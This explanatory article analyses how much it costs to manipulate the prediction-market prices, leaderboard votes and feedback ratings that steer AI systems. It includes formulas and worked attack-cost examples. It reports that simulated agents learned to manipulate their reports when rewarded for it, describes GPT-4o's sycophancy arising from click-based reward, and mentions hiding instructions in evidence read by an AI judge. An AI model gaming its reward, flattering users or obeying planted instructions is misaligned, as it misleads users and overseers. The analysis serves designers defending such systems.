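# How much it costs to manipulate the crowd or market judgment that steers an AI system

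## AI systems that follow a crowd or a market, and what "cost" means

Some AI systems take their direction from many people at once. A market price can determine which action a software agent takes next, visitors' votes can determine how chatbots rank, and thumbs-up clicks can feed the reward that shapes a model during training. A program combines the trades, votes or ratings into one number or ranking, called the aggregated signal, and the AI system or its developer acts on it. Anyone who can shift the signal can therefore influence the system. How serious this weakness is depends largely on how much money it costs to shift the signal and how much the shift is worth to whoever wants it.

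Votes on public leaderboards and ratings used in training already influence commercial models. Markets that choose an AI system's actions are so far mostly proposals and simulations.

### A market price that picks an action

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on a future event. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so traders who pay 40 cents for it put the chance at roughly 40%. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket was about $24 billion in April 2026, up from less than $5 billion seven months earlier. But *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that prediction markets stay thin on all but prominent questions. A thin market has low liquidity, so a small sum moves the price a long way.

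Organisers who want a price on an obscure question can fund an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets its price by a formula. The best-known formula, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, limits the program's losses to an amount the organiser knows in advance.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of prediction markets, one for each possible action, and a rule that turns their prices into a choice. Suppose an AI agent that runs a company's servers must pick between two software patches. Traders bet in one market on whether outages would fall with patch A, and in another on whether they would fall with patch B. The agent installs the patch whose market has the higher price. The organiser later pays out on that patch and cancels the bets on the other, because nobody will learn what it would have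 done. Futarchy applies the same idea to governance. An organisation adopts a proposal if prices in a decision market indicate that it would improve a measure the members have chosen.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version for AI in his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People would supply a small amount of carefully considered judgment to serve as the goal, and AIs would make the very large number of decisions needed to pursue it. Buterin wanted an open market in which any AI, or any person working with one, could compete, rather than a single AI in charge. Futarchy was one of the mechanisms he considered. Parts of this exist outside AI. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) mentions projects that have built futarchy tools for blockchain organisations.

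Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision market with learning agents. A decision-maker had to pick one of two urns, hoping for the "red" type, and software agents with private hints about the contents reported probabilities in turn. When the decision-maker always took the urn with the higher final probability, the agents learned to manipulate their reports, although the choices often turned out surprisingly well. Nobody had programmed the agents to manipulate; they had adjusted toward higher scores. When the decision-maker instead chose partly at random, and scaled up the scores on unlikely picks to compensate, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a market's payoff rule is the reward that trading agents learn from. Agents will therefore tend to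 learn manipulation if the rule rewards it, so the attacker in a market full of AI traders may be a program whose owner never planned an attack.

### Votes that rank models

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It runs a public contest in which a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks the better one before seeing their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking, and one person may vote as many times as they like. Arena then uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to give each chatbot a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one chatbot beats the other.

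The gaps between the top models are small. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, and places seven to ten were within two points of each other, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. On the usual Elo scale, a seven-point lead means that the leader wins about 51 of every 100 decided contests against the runner-up, and a two-point lead means 50.3. These differences are within the margin of error, and IT之家 tells its readers to treat them as ties, though headlines about who is "number one" often ignore this.

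The leaderboard steers AI systems through people, since no program acts on it automatically. In an earlier statement, LMArena told its voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models, which models they release and what they improve next. The company has an interest in saying so, but it also shares part of its voting data with developers, so the votes can directly influence their work.

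### Ratings that become reward

Learning from human feedback turns people's preferences into a training target. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. From those comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and finally adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the standard assumption is that a person prefers A with probability

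1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, and Liu and colleagues stress that reward training and arena-style ranking share the same structure of paired comparisons. The large difference for an attacker is that a vote on Arena affects the ranking of models, while a reward model must generalise from rated comparisons to prompts that nobody rated, so a batch of false ratings on one subject may alter answers on another.

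Feedback from ordinary users already reaches training in this way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Most of the company's pre-release tests had looked good. The clicks helped to change a product with a huge audience, even though nobody had attacked it.

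### What an attack costs

Suppose a shop's AI purchasing agent orders extra stock whenever a prediction market puts the chance of a port strike above 50%. A contract that pays $1 if the strike happens trades at 40 cents, which matches the true chance of 40%. A wholesaler who wants the order buys 10,000 contracts at an average of 50 cents each, pushing the price to 60 cents. The outlay, meaning the money the attacker must put down, is $5,000. But the contracts have an expected payout of $4,000, so the expected loss, which is the outlay minus that payout, is only $1,000.

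The $1,000 loss is an average over many such attempts. In any one attempt, the wholesaler makes $5,000 if there is a strike and loses the full $5,000 if there isn't. The outlay still limits who can try, because the attacker must have the money and leave it in the market until the bets settle. But whether the attempt is worth making depends on the expected loss, so a designer who quotes the $5,000 outlay as "the cost of an attack" overstates the cost by a factor of five in this example.

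Votes and ratings work differently from markets. Voting on Arena is free and there is no stake to recover, so a manipulator pays only for fake accounts (Sybils), which one party runs to look like many independent people, and for the workers or bots that operate them.

The value of an extra account depends on how the system counts contributions. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by a deployed AI agent pay into one fund to keep it running or another to halt it. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which favours many small contributors over one rich one. In the paper's worked example, five supporters give 4 units each and a lone objector gives 36. The supporters pay only 20 units in total but score (5 × √4)² = 100 against the objector's 36, so the agent gets its computing power. If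 the objector instead splits the same 36 units equally among three accounts, the score becomes (3 × √12)² = 108 and the agent stops. This attack requires two extra identities but no extra contribution. The paper assumes that an outside system has already verified every contributor as a distinct human, so in practice the scheme is about as secure as that verification.

The cost of manipulation also includes the risk of detection, calculated as the chance of getting caught times the penalty. Good records alone do not make this risk large. Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain, and Dai and colleagues could identify 821 wallets, out of roughly 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the contracts they classed as manipulated. But they inferred manipulation from the profits, without direct evidence of intent, and wallets are pseudonymous, so someone would still have to find the owners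 and prove the case.

On the other side stands the attacker's benefit: what the changed action, ranking or reward is worth to the attacker. An attack pays when

p × B > L + A + D

where B is the benefit, p the chance that the attack succeeds, L the expected loss on trades, A the cost of accounts and labour, and D the expected penalty. Give the wholesaler $300 of expenses under A and a 5% chance of a $4,000 fine, which makes D $200. The net cost is then $1,500. If the push has an even chance of triggering the order (other traders may bring the price back down before the agent reads it), the attack pays once the order is worth more than $3,000 to the wholesaler.

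The chance p should cover only orders that the shop would not have placed anyway. In a decision market, L depends on the result because the organiser refunds bets on actions not taken, so an attacker who bets on an action to get it chosen gets the stake back if it isn't.

B is usually the hardest term for a designer to estimate, since it may come entirely from outside the market and need not be related to how much money the market holds. It can also come from inside the market. *Replication Markets* (2020), which discusses markets that forecast whether published studies will hold up when someone repeats them, raises the possibility that a trader will push prices so that the organisers choose to repeat the studies on which that trader stands to win most.

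### Where an attacker can push

The wholesaler manipulated the signal directly by buying until the price moved. Researchers have also moved prices deliberately. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) did so in 817 markets and could still see the effects 60 days later.

An attacker can also manipulate the event or price that settles the bets. Polymarket lists a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window no lower than it began. Someone who holds that contract can trade Bitcoin itself just before the close to push the price up, and profits if the gain on the contract exceeds the cost of the push. The push can fail because other people's orders arrive at the same moment. Dai and colleagues found that sides the market rated at least 90% likely to win shortly before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but lost 34% of the time when a suspected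 push ran against them.

If the wholesaler in the earlier example can also stir up trouble at the port and raise the chance of a strike from 40% to 55%, the 10,000 contracts are worth $5,500. The trade then earns $500 on average, before counting any benefit from the order or the cost of stirring up trouble. Chen and colleagues accept that some contracts tempt traders to cause the event, and would keep those contracts off the market. They also worry about the evidence used to settle contracts, since an interested party can publish misleading documents or hide instructions in them for an AI judge to read. That evidence can be unreliable even without an attacker. In their simulation, paying a monitoring agent for every report, rather than only for new evidence, raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per run.

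Votes and ratings never settle, so a manipulator has no settlement to target. No later event proves an Arena vote wrong, so a dishonest vote doesn't lose money the way a false trade does, and it costs no more than an honest one.

The final factor is the rule that turns the signal into an action. If the rule has a sharp threshold, an attacker knows exactly how far to push the signal. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) makes this point about election odds, where a small pricing error near 0.5 is enough to flip the apparent winner. If the strike contract had stood at 49 cents, the wholesaler could have triggered the order by moving the price less than two cents. The details of a rule can matter as much as its threshold. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the leaderboard, reweights the data to treat models with few contests fairly. Outsiders can use the open code and the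 public samples of votes to check the ranking, but an attacker can also use them to test on a laptop how a given batch of votes would change it.

People with inside influence can change the rule for using a signal without touching the signal itself. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* warns that a handful of parties may settle the exact form of a futarchy decision even when the members approve it in a routine vote. People who control an AI system's training could similarly change the weight given to each reward signal, which OpenAI says shapes the model's final behaviour. Its 2025 update seems to have been partly an accident of this kind. In the company's early assessment, the new signal from users' clicks and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Someone able to edit those weights could manipulate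 the model deliberately without using fake accounts.

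## Working out what it costs to move a market price

The wholesaler in the port-strike example needed 10,000 contracts to push the price from 40 to 60 cents. In practice, the number depends on who is selling. On many small markets the seller is an automated market maker, whose formula determines the exact cost. On the largest exchanges the sellers are other traders, so the cost depends on the offers they have posted.

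Most of the calculations below use the same ten-point push. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 0.50, which is also the true chance of the event, and an attacker buys until the price reaches 0.60. In the formulas, p is the price before the push and p′ is the price after it. The figures exclude trading fees unless stated otherwise.

### The constant-product rule

Rasooly and Rozzi describe the rule behind Manifold, the forecasting site where they ran their experiment. The program holds a reserve of y "yes" shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, and n "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Its price for a yes share is n/(n + y). One share of each kind always pays $1 in total, so when a buyer hands over x dollars, the program can safely create x new pairs. It keeps all the new no shares and gives the buyer q yes shares, just enough to bring the product of the two reserves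 back to its old value:

(y + x − q) × (n + x) = y × n

Yes shares are now scarcer in the reserve, so the next one costs more.

Start with 1,000 shares of each kind. At a price of 0.60 the program must hold 1.5 no shares for every yes share, because 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and the product must still be 1,000,000. Only one pair of numbers fits: 1,224.7 no shares and 816.5 yes shares. The no reserve grew by 224.7, so the attacker paid $224.7. In return the attacker got 1,000 + 224.7 − 816.5 = 408.2 yes shares. At a true chance of 0.50 these are worth $204.1 on average, and the expected loss is $20.6. For any other push,

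outlay = √(y × n) × [√(p′/(1 − p′)) − √(p/(1 − p))]

and doubling both reserves doubles the outlay and the loss.

Manifold uses a slightly more general version, which lets a market open at a price other than 50% without wasting shares. In their main experiment there, Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 units of the site's play currency, then worth about $2. In a follow-up on markets whose currency users could redeem for dollars, they were willing to spend up to $500 on a four-point move but never needed more than $175. If the market that required $175 stood at 50%, the expected loss on that trade was about $7.

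### Hanson's logarithmic rule

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned this into a market by letting anyone replace the current probability with their own. The newcomer collects the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. In the logarithmic market scoring rule, the score is b × ln(r), where r is the probability given to the actual outcome, ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number the organiser chooses.

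With b = 1,000, an attacker who raises the market probability from 0.50 to 0.60 gains 1,000 × ln(0.60/0.50) = $182.3 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the attacker loses 1,000 × ln(0.50/0.40) = $223.1, because the probability given to the actual outcome has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40.

Most markets present the same bet as a purchase of shares. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, give the usual form. If the program has sold Y yes shares and N no shares, it has a cost function

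C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a yes share is e^(Y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, and the price of a no share, 1 − p, is e^(N/b) divided by the same sum. It follows that C = N − b × ln(1 − p). A buyer of yes shares leaves N alone, so

outlay = b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))

which again gives $223.1 for the ten-point push. The attacker receives b × ln(1.5) = 405.5 shares, because the odds have risen from 1 to 1.5.

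With a true chance of 0.50, the expected loss is half of $223.1 minus half of $182.3, or $20.4. In general, if the market started at the true chance p,

expected loss = b × [p × ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the pushed one. It is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero only when the two are equal.

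The wholesaler's trade fits this rule with b at about 12,330.

The formula assumes that the market price was right before the attack. If the price is 0.50 but the true chance is 0.55, the attacker still pays $223.1 for 405.5 shares, but they are now worth $223.0 on average, so the push to 0.60 costs about 14 cents. The first half of the push corrected an error, and the profit on it offset nearly all of the loss on the second half. An attacker with information that the price doesn't yet reflect can therefore wait until the true chance lies between the price and the target. A designer rarely knows the true chance, so the $20 is an estimate for a well-priced market, not a guaranteed minimum.

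### Small pushes cost very little

The costs below are for moving the price by different amounts from 0.50, with b = 1,000 for the logarithmic rule and 1,000 shares of each kind for the constant-product rule.

| New price | Outlay, logarithmic | Expected loss, logarithmic | Outlay, constant product | Expected loss, constant product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $20.2 | $0.20 | $20.2 | $0.20 |
| 0.55 | $105.4 | $5.0 | $105.5 | $5.0 |
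| 0.60 | $223.1 | $20.4 | $224.7 | $20.6 |
| 0.70 | $510.8 | $87.2 | $527.5 | $91.1 |
| 0.90 | $1,609 | $511 | $2,000 | $667 |

The outlay grows roughly in line with the size of a small push, but the expected loss grows with its square. The attacker buys the first share at almost exactly its fair price and overpays for each later share by however far the price has already moved. A push twice as long therefore takes about twice as many shares at about twice the average overpayment. For a small push of size d under the logarithmic rule,

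expected loss ≈ b × d² / (2 × p × (1 − p))

which at p = 0.50 is 2 × b × d². The constant-product rule gives the same result at 0.50 if b equals the number of shares in each reserve.

The expected loss grows with the square of the price move, which matters most when an AI system acts on a threshold. The wholesaler pushed the price ten cents further than the order required. Stopping just above 50 cents would have taken an outlay of about $2,250 and cut the expected loss from $1,000 to about $250.

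The cost also depends on the starting price. With b = 1,000, a push from 0.05 to 0.15 takes only $111 up front, half as much as the push from 0.50 to 0.60. But its expected loss is $51, two and a half times as much, because the attacker is buying shares that will probably be worthless. An attacker with little cash can therefore afford to push a long shot, but repeating the attack many times is expensive.

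### Where the attacker's money goes

Suppose another trader notices that 0.60 is too high and brings the price back to 0.50. Under the logarithmic rule, this counter-trader pays $182.3 for 405.5 "no" shares, which are worth $202.7 on average. The expected gain of $20.4 equals the attacker's expected loss. Under the constant-product rule, both amounts are $20.6. If nobody corrects the price, the attacker's expected loss goes to the market maker, which reduces the sponsor's expected bill.

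The reward for correcting a price is therefore as small as the penalty for distorting it. A trader who corrects a one-point distortion stands to gain 20 cents and has to lock up about $20 until the event settles. Real traders may or may not respond to such rewards, but a designer can't make small distortions cheap for the attacker and still count on other traders to correct them.

### Selling the shares back

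The expected loss assumes that the attacker holds the shares until they settle. Under both formulas, selling them earlier may cost much less. Hanson shows that the total a scoring-rule market pays out depends only on its first and last probabilities, however many trades come between them. The constant-product rule has the same property, because the program always returns to the same product. Without fees, an attacker who pushes the price to 0.60 and sells everything back before anyone else trades therefore recovers the whole $223.1. With a fee of 1% on each trade, the round trip costs about $4.50.

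An AI system that reads the price at one predictable instant is exposed to this attack. The attacker needs $223 for a few seconds and doesn't incur the expected loss from the formula. Making b larger helps little, because it raises the outlay and the fees, but an undisturbed round trip still loses nothing apart from those fees.

The manoeuvre fails if a counter-trader returns the price to 0.50 before the attacker sells. Selling the 405.5 shares then pushes the price down to 0.40 and brings in only $182.3, a loss of $40.8. That is twice the expected loss from holding the shares, so the attacker does better to wait for the event. An averaging window is useful partly because it gives other traders time to act between the purchase and the sale.

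### What the protection costs the sponsor

An automated market maker needs a sponsor to fund it. Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor loses most if traders drive the price almost to certainty and turn out to be right. If the price starts at 0.50, the sponsor's loss approaches b × ln(1/0.50), or b × ln 2. With b = 1,000, this is $693, which is 34 times the $20.4 that the ten-point push costs an attacker.

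*Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) points out that the parameter b controls both the sponsor's maximum loss and the market's liquidity. A sponsor therefore can't add liquidity without risking a larger loss. To make a manipulator expect to lose $1,000 on a ten-point push from 0.50, the sponsor must set b at about 49,000 and risk losing up to about $34,000. To impose the same expected loss on a five-point push, the sponsor would have to risk about $138,000.

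The $693 is a maximum, and the sponsor pays less if the market ends less certain. A sponsor who knows something about the outcome can save money by opening the market at a better-informed price. Hanson calculates that a sponsor who opens at their own honest estimate should expect to pay at most b times the entropy of that estimate, a measure of its uncertainty. For an opening price of 0.90 and b = 1,000, this is $325. But the worst case rises to $2,303, because the sponsor pays heavily if traders correctly move the price toward the unlikely outcome.

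The constant-product market of the same depth at 0.50 has a larger worst-case loss. Its sponsor spends $1,000 to create 1,000 pairs of shares, and can lose nearly all of it if traders empty the reserve of winning shares. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, among market makers in a broad class with the same maximum loss, none can be deeper than another at every price. The logarithmic rule is deeper near 0.50, while a market maker based on logarithmic utility is deeper near the extremes. The constant-product rule is of this second type, because keeping a product constant also keeps the sum of the logarithms constant. With $693 at risk in each, the logarithmic market is harder to move between about 0.14 and 0.86, and the constant-product market is harder to move outside that range. A designer should prefer the logarithmic rule if the system acts at 0.50,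 and the constant-product rule if it reacts only to a price above 0.95.

The sponsor's possible loss grows when an AI system needs many forecasts. With a hundred separate two-outcome markets at b = 1,000, the sponsor could lose up to $69,300. Moshrefi and colleagues study the harder case of overlapping questions, such as bets that several events will all happen, where separate markets make the sponsor pay repeatedly for the same information. They replayed recorded Kalshi trades on 83 basketball games through two designs with the same b. The sponsor would have lost $174,050 in total with separate markets and earned $31 with a design that carried information from single events into the combined bets. A sponsor can therefore avoid some of the cost, but with the shared design, a trade that moves the price of a single event also moves the price of every combination that contains it.

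How large b should be depends on what the price is used for. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as what the sponsor pays for information and argues that it should reflect the importance of the question. If the price also steers an AI system, the choice of b must also account for what an attacker would gain by moving the price.

### How an order book differs

Kalshi and Polymarket have no such formula. Each runs an order book, a list of standing offers to sell at 51 cents, 52 cents and so on, and to buy at 49, 48 and below. An attacker raises the price by buying the sell offers one after another, lowest price first. The attacker spends the sum of price times quantity for every offer taken, and expects to lose the sum of (price − true chance) times quantity.

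Suppose traders offer 40 contracts at each cent from 51 to 60. An attacker who buys all 400 pays $222 for contracts worth $200 on average, so the expected loss is $22. These figures are close to the two formulas' results because a logarithmic market with b = 1,000 also sells about 40 shares per cent of price movement near 0.50. The loss in an evenly filled order book also grows with the square of the price change.

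Orders in real markets are often spread fairly evenly across price levels. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, examined the ten best price levels in 547 Polymarket markets from early 2026. The best level held a median of about 14% of the contracts on offer, and each of the other nine held 8% to 10%. But in 9% of the markets, the best level held more than half. In those markets, an attacker who buys everything at the best level can then move the price several more steps for little extra money.

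Selling the contracts back is harder than in a market priced by a formula. After the attacker has bought everything up to 60 cents, the highest offer to buy is still at 49. If the book holds 40 contracts at each cent from 49 down to 40, selling the 400 contracts back raises $178, for a loss of $44. The attacker gets a better price only if other traders mistake the purchases for news and raise their bids, which can happen. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that purchases moved prices more in markets about one company or person, where insiders are more likely, than in markets about the wider economy. The people posting offers can't tell an insider from a manipulator, so an attacker probably gets more movement for the same money in the markets where they fear insiders most.

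An order book can also change within seconds. When a large buyer appears, traders may cancel their offers, which makes moving the price cheaper than an estimate based on the original book, or add new ones, which makes it more expensive. An automated market maker is more predictable because its formula commits it to sell at every price.

Anyone estimating the cost must also decide what "the price" means. In the example, the last trade was at 60 cents and the next seller is asking 61, but the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell is only 55. An attacker can raise the midpoint by posting a bid at 59, which costs nothing unless someone sells at that price. Bartlett and O'Hara explain that Kalshi rejects any order that the trader's account doesn't fully cover, so an attacker there must still have the cash.

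### Why trading volume is a poor guide

The cost of moving a market price depends on what is for sale now, not on the trading volume that platforms display prominently, which counts what people have traded over a period. In the logarithmic market with b = 1,000, one person could buy and resell the same 405 shares a hundred times. This would raise the displayed volume by more than $44,000, but the next push would cost the same as before.

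Some traders do produce such volume. Dubach searched 600 Polymarket markets for wallets that traded with themselves and pairs of wallets that quickly reversed a trade with each other. These trades made up about 1% of the total in the median market and 22% in the worst. The method misses more elaborate schemes.

Market depth grows more slowly than genuine trading volume. Among 313 markets, Dubach found that depth rose with roughly the 0.41 power of volume, after adjusting for age, category, price and time to closing. A market with ten times the volume of another therefore had only about 2.6 times the depth. Assuming that depth is proportional to volume would overestimate the cost of moving the busier market's price almost fourfold.

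Totals for a whole platform are even less informative. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, reported that the two exchanges had handled nearly $100 billion since they opened, but that liquidity was patchy in contracts on financial and economic events, where trades moved prices a great deal. Moshrefi and colleagues counted 11.4 million Kalshi trades in combined bets during one week of September 2026, spread across 5.76 million markets, or about two trades per market.

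Using past trades to estimate how far a push would move the price is more promising, but the estimate can have the wrong sign. The usual measure, Kyle's lambda, is the price change that goes with a given amount of net buying. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found mostly negative values between 2022 and 2026, as though buying lowered the price, and suggests that the movement of prices toward 0 or 1 before settlement distorts the measure. Polymarket's live order-book feed also doesn't record whether the buyer or the seller started a trade, and Dubach found that guesses based on the feed matched the blockchain record only about 59% of the time. When Dubach replaced the guesses with the true directions, the estimated effect of buying changed sign in 15 of 25 markets in one week and 13 of 30 in the next. In a market that sets prices by formula, a designer can avoid the problem by reading b or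 the reserves directly. For an order book, the nearest equivalent is to repeatedly add up the standing offers between the current price and the threshold, since an attacker will choose the moment when the sum is smallest.

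## Judging whether other traders will push the price back: theory and laboratory experiments

A designer who knows the cost of pushing a price still doesn't know how long the price will stay where it was pushed. If other traders push it back before the AI system reads it, the attacker has spent money without influencing the system. Some economists argue that other traders will respond, and even that manipulators make prices more accurate. Laboratory experiments support this argument under some conditions and contradict it under others.

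### How a manipulator could improve the price

In most markets, some people trade for reasons unrelated to information about the event. Economists call them noise traders, and on average they lose money to people who know more. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, treat a manipulator as another noise trader. The manipulator buys to raise the price, not because the contract is underpriced, so better-informed traders can expect to profit at the manipulator's expense. That prospect leads them to do more research and place larger orders, which bring more information into the price and can make it more accurate on average.

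Hanson and Oprea adapted a model by Albert Kyle, the economist behind Kyle's lambda. In a simple version of Kyle's model, n traders each pay to learn what a contract is really worth. Everyone else is uncertain about that value, with a standard deviation of σ_v. The noise traders' combined orders vary at random, with a standard deviation of σ_u contracts. The dealers who set the price see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell informed traders from noise traders. Before paying for research, each informed trader earns on average

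σ_v × σ_u / (√n × (n + 1))

and the pricing error that remains has a standard deviation of σ_v / √(n + 1). More noise raises the profit but leaves the error unchanged, because informed traders can hide proportionally larger orders in it.

Suppose that σ_v is 20 cents, σ_u is 1,000 contracts and research costs $60. A single informed trader earns $100 before paying for the research. If a second one joined, each would earn only $47, so just one trader does the research and the error is 14.1 cents. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders then double the noise to 2,000 contracts, two informed traders would earn $94 each, while three would earn $58 each, so two do the research. The error falls to 11.5 cents only because the second trader enters, and would otherwise stay at 14.1 cents.

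In Hanson and Oprea's model, the predictable part of a manipulator's aim has no effect on the price, and only the uncertain part acts as noise. If everyone expects the port-strike wholesaler to buy 10,000 contracts, they discount those purchases in advance. If the wholesaler then failed to buy, the price would drop below the true chance.

This result holds on average. Hanson separates two effects in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Once everyone else has settled on their trades, a manipulator who buys raises the price. But averaged over everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know, the possibility of manipulation makes the price more accurate. An AI system that acts on a single reading of the price can still suffer from the first effect, because an attacker who wants the order more than the market expects may get it, even if the market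 has become more accurate on average.

### What the argument requires

Hanson grants that the theory is no guarantee. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes, among other things, that traders care only about expected profit, can put effort into gathering information, and are unsure what the manipulator wants. For a designer, these assumptions amount to four practical conditions.

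Traders must suspect that a manipulator may be present. When the wholesaler pushes the strike contract from 40 to 60 cents, the purchases look just like those of someone with news from the port. Suppose a counter-trader thinks the buyer is equally likely to be manipulating, in which case the right price is 40 cents, or informed, in which case it is 60. The counter-trader's best estimate is then 50 cents, so they have no reason to push the price lower than that. Half of the distortion remains, and the price is exactly at the shop's threshold.

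They also need capital and a tolerance for risk. Reversing the wholesaler's whole push costs $5,000, which buys 10,000 "no" contracts that pay out $6,000 on average. The expected gain is $1,000, but there is a 40% chance of losing the full $5,000. A fund that makes hundreds of such trades can accept that risk, while an individual trader may correct only part of the distortion.

Other traders have to push the price back before the AI system reads it. In the model, much of the protection comes from research that traders do because they expect a manipulator. When a market is attacked once, unexpectedly, only the traders who were already watching it are there to correct the price.

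Finally, traders must be able to learn the truth at a reasonable cost. The profit from correcting a price is proportional to the square of the distortion. In a logarithmic market with b = 1,000 and a price near 0.50, if checking the facts costs $50, a distortion smaller than about 16 percentage points isn't worth investigating.

### Experiments in which accuracy survived

In a laboratory market the researchers choose the true value, so they can measure how far manipulation moves the price from it. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, describe an early test by Hanson, Oprea and Porter from 2006. The asset had three possible values. The researchers ruled out one wrong value for half of the traders and the other wrong value for the rest, so the group had enough information to work out the true value. Some traders also received a bonus that grew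 with the median trading price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The others knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation was ineffective. This fits the model's prediction for a manipulator whose aim is known, but it doesn't test what happens when traders can't guess which way the manipulator will push.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added people who only watched the market. Tila and Porter describe the experiment in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*. Eight traders exchanged tickets that paid either 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two times in three. Five observers without clues followed the bids, offers and trades live, then guessed the tickets' value and earned money if they were right. In some sessions, four of the eight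 traders also earned a bonus for drawing the observers' guesses toward a target. The target was the true value in half of the rounds and the wrong one in the rest.

The manipulators raised the average price by 7 points when their target was 100, but had no effect on it when the target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' guesses became less accurate.

Tila and Porter then showed new observers only the price history from the same markets, without the live bids and offers. The table gives the chance, estimated from their regression, that an individual observer made the guess supported by the eight clues combined.

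| What the observer saw | Manipulators present | Clues split five to three | All eight clues agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live bids, offers and trades | No | 63% | 89% |
| Live bids, offers and trades | Yes | 59% | 82% |
| Price history only | No | 60% | 83% |
| Price history only | Yes | 51% | 55% |

When manipulators were present, observers who saw only prices did no better than chance, within the margin of error. Even the live observers did somewhat worse in this analysis. An AI system that reads only a price feed is in much the same position as the observers who saw only prices.

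### An experiment in which manipulators won

Deck and colleagues made conditions easier for the manipulator. Eight traders again had clues that were right two times in three, and each started every three-minute period with 300 units of laboratory money. In most periods of the manipulation session, one manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the cash in the market. The manipulator knew the true outcome and was paid only according to how much money a separate group of forecasters put on the wrong event. The pay was $12.50 for a period in which they put all their money on it and $6.25 if they put half. The researchers gave this role to people who had traded well in an earlier session. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be active, but not when.

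The researchers compared average prices with the price that someone who had seen all eight clues would have calculated. In two sessions without manipulators, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so the price had lost almost all its information. Inexperienced forecasters did worse than chance and tended to put more money on the wrong event.

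The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, although nobody paid them to. The ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their money in those periods. Knowing the outcome in advance presumably helped the manipulators, so an attacker with inside information, such as a wholesaler with friends in the dockers' union, may on average break even or profit.

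Several design differences could explain why these manipulators succeeded where Oprea and colleagues' had failed. In the earlier experiment, the manipulators bore their own trading losses, and each had a reason to let the other three pay for moving the price. Deck and colleagues' manipulator worked alone, with plenty of money and nothing to lose by trading. This manipulator also always aimed to make people believe the opposite of the truth. Hanson's argument assumes that manipulators' trades are unrelated to the truth, so it does not cover this case.

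The most plausible explanation is that the manipulator held a lot of money and didn't care about losing it, which is also how Deck and colleagues interpret their result. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The total amount of cash alone doesn't explain the result, because prices were still informative in a session where ordinary traders shared the same total and there was no manipulator. The manipulator also couldn't simply outspend the eight other traders, who together had twice as much money. Those traders probably lacked the confidence to correct the price more than the cash, because each had only one unreliable clue about whether it was wrong.

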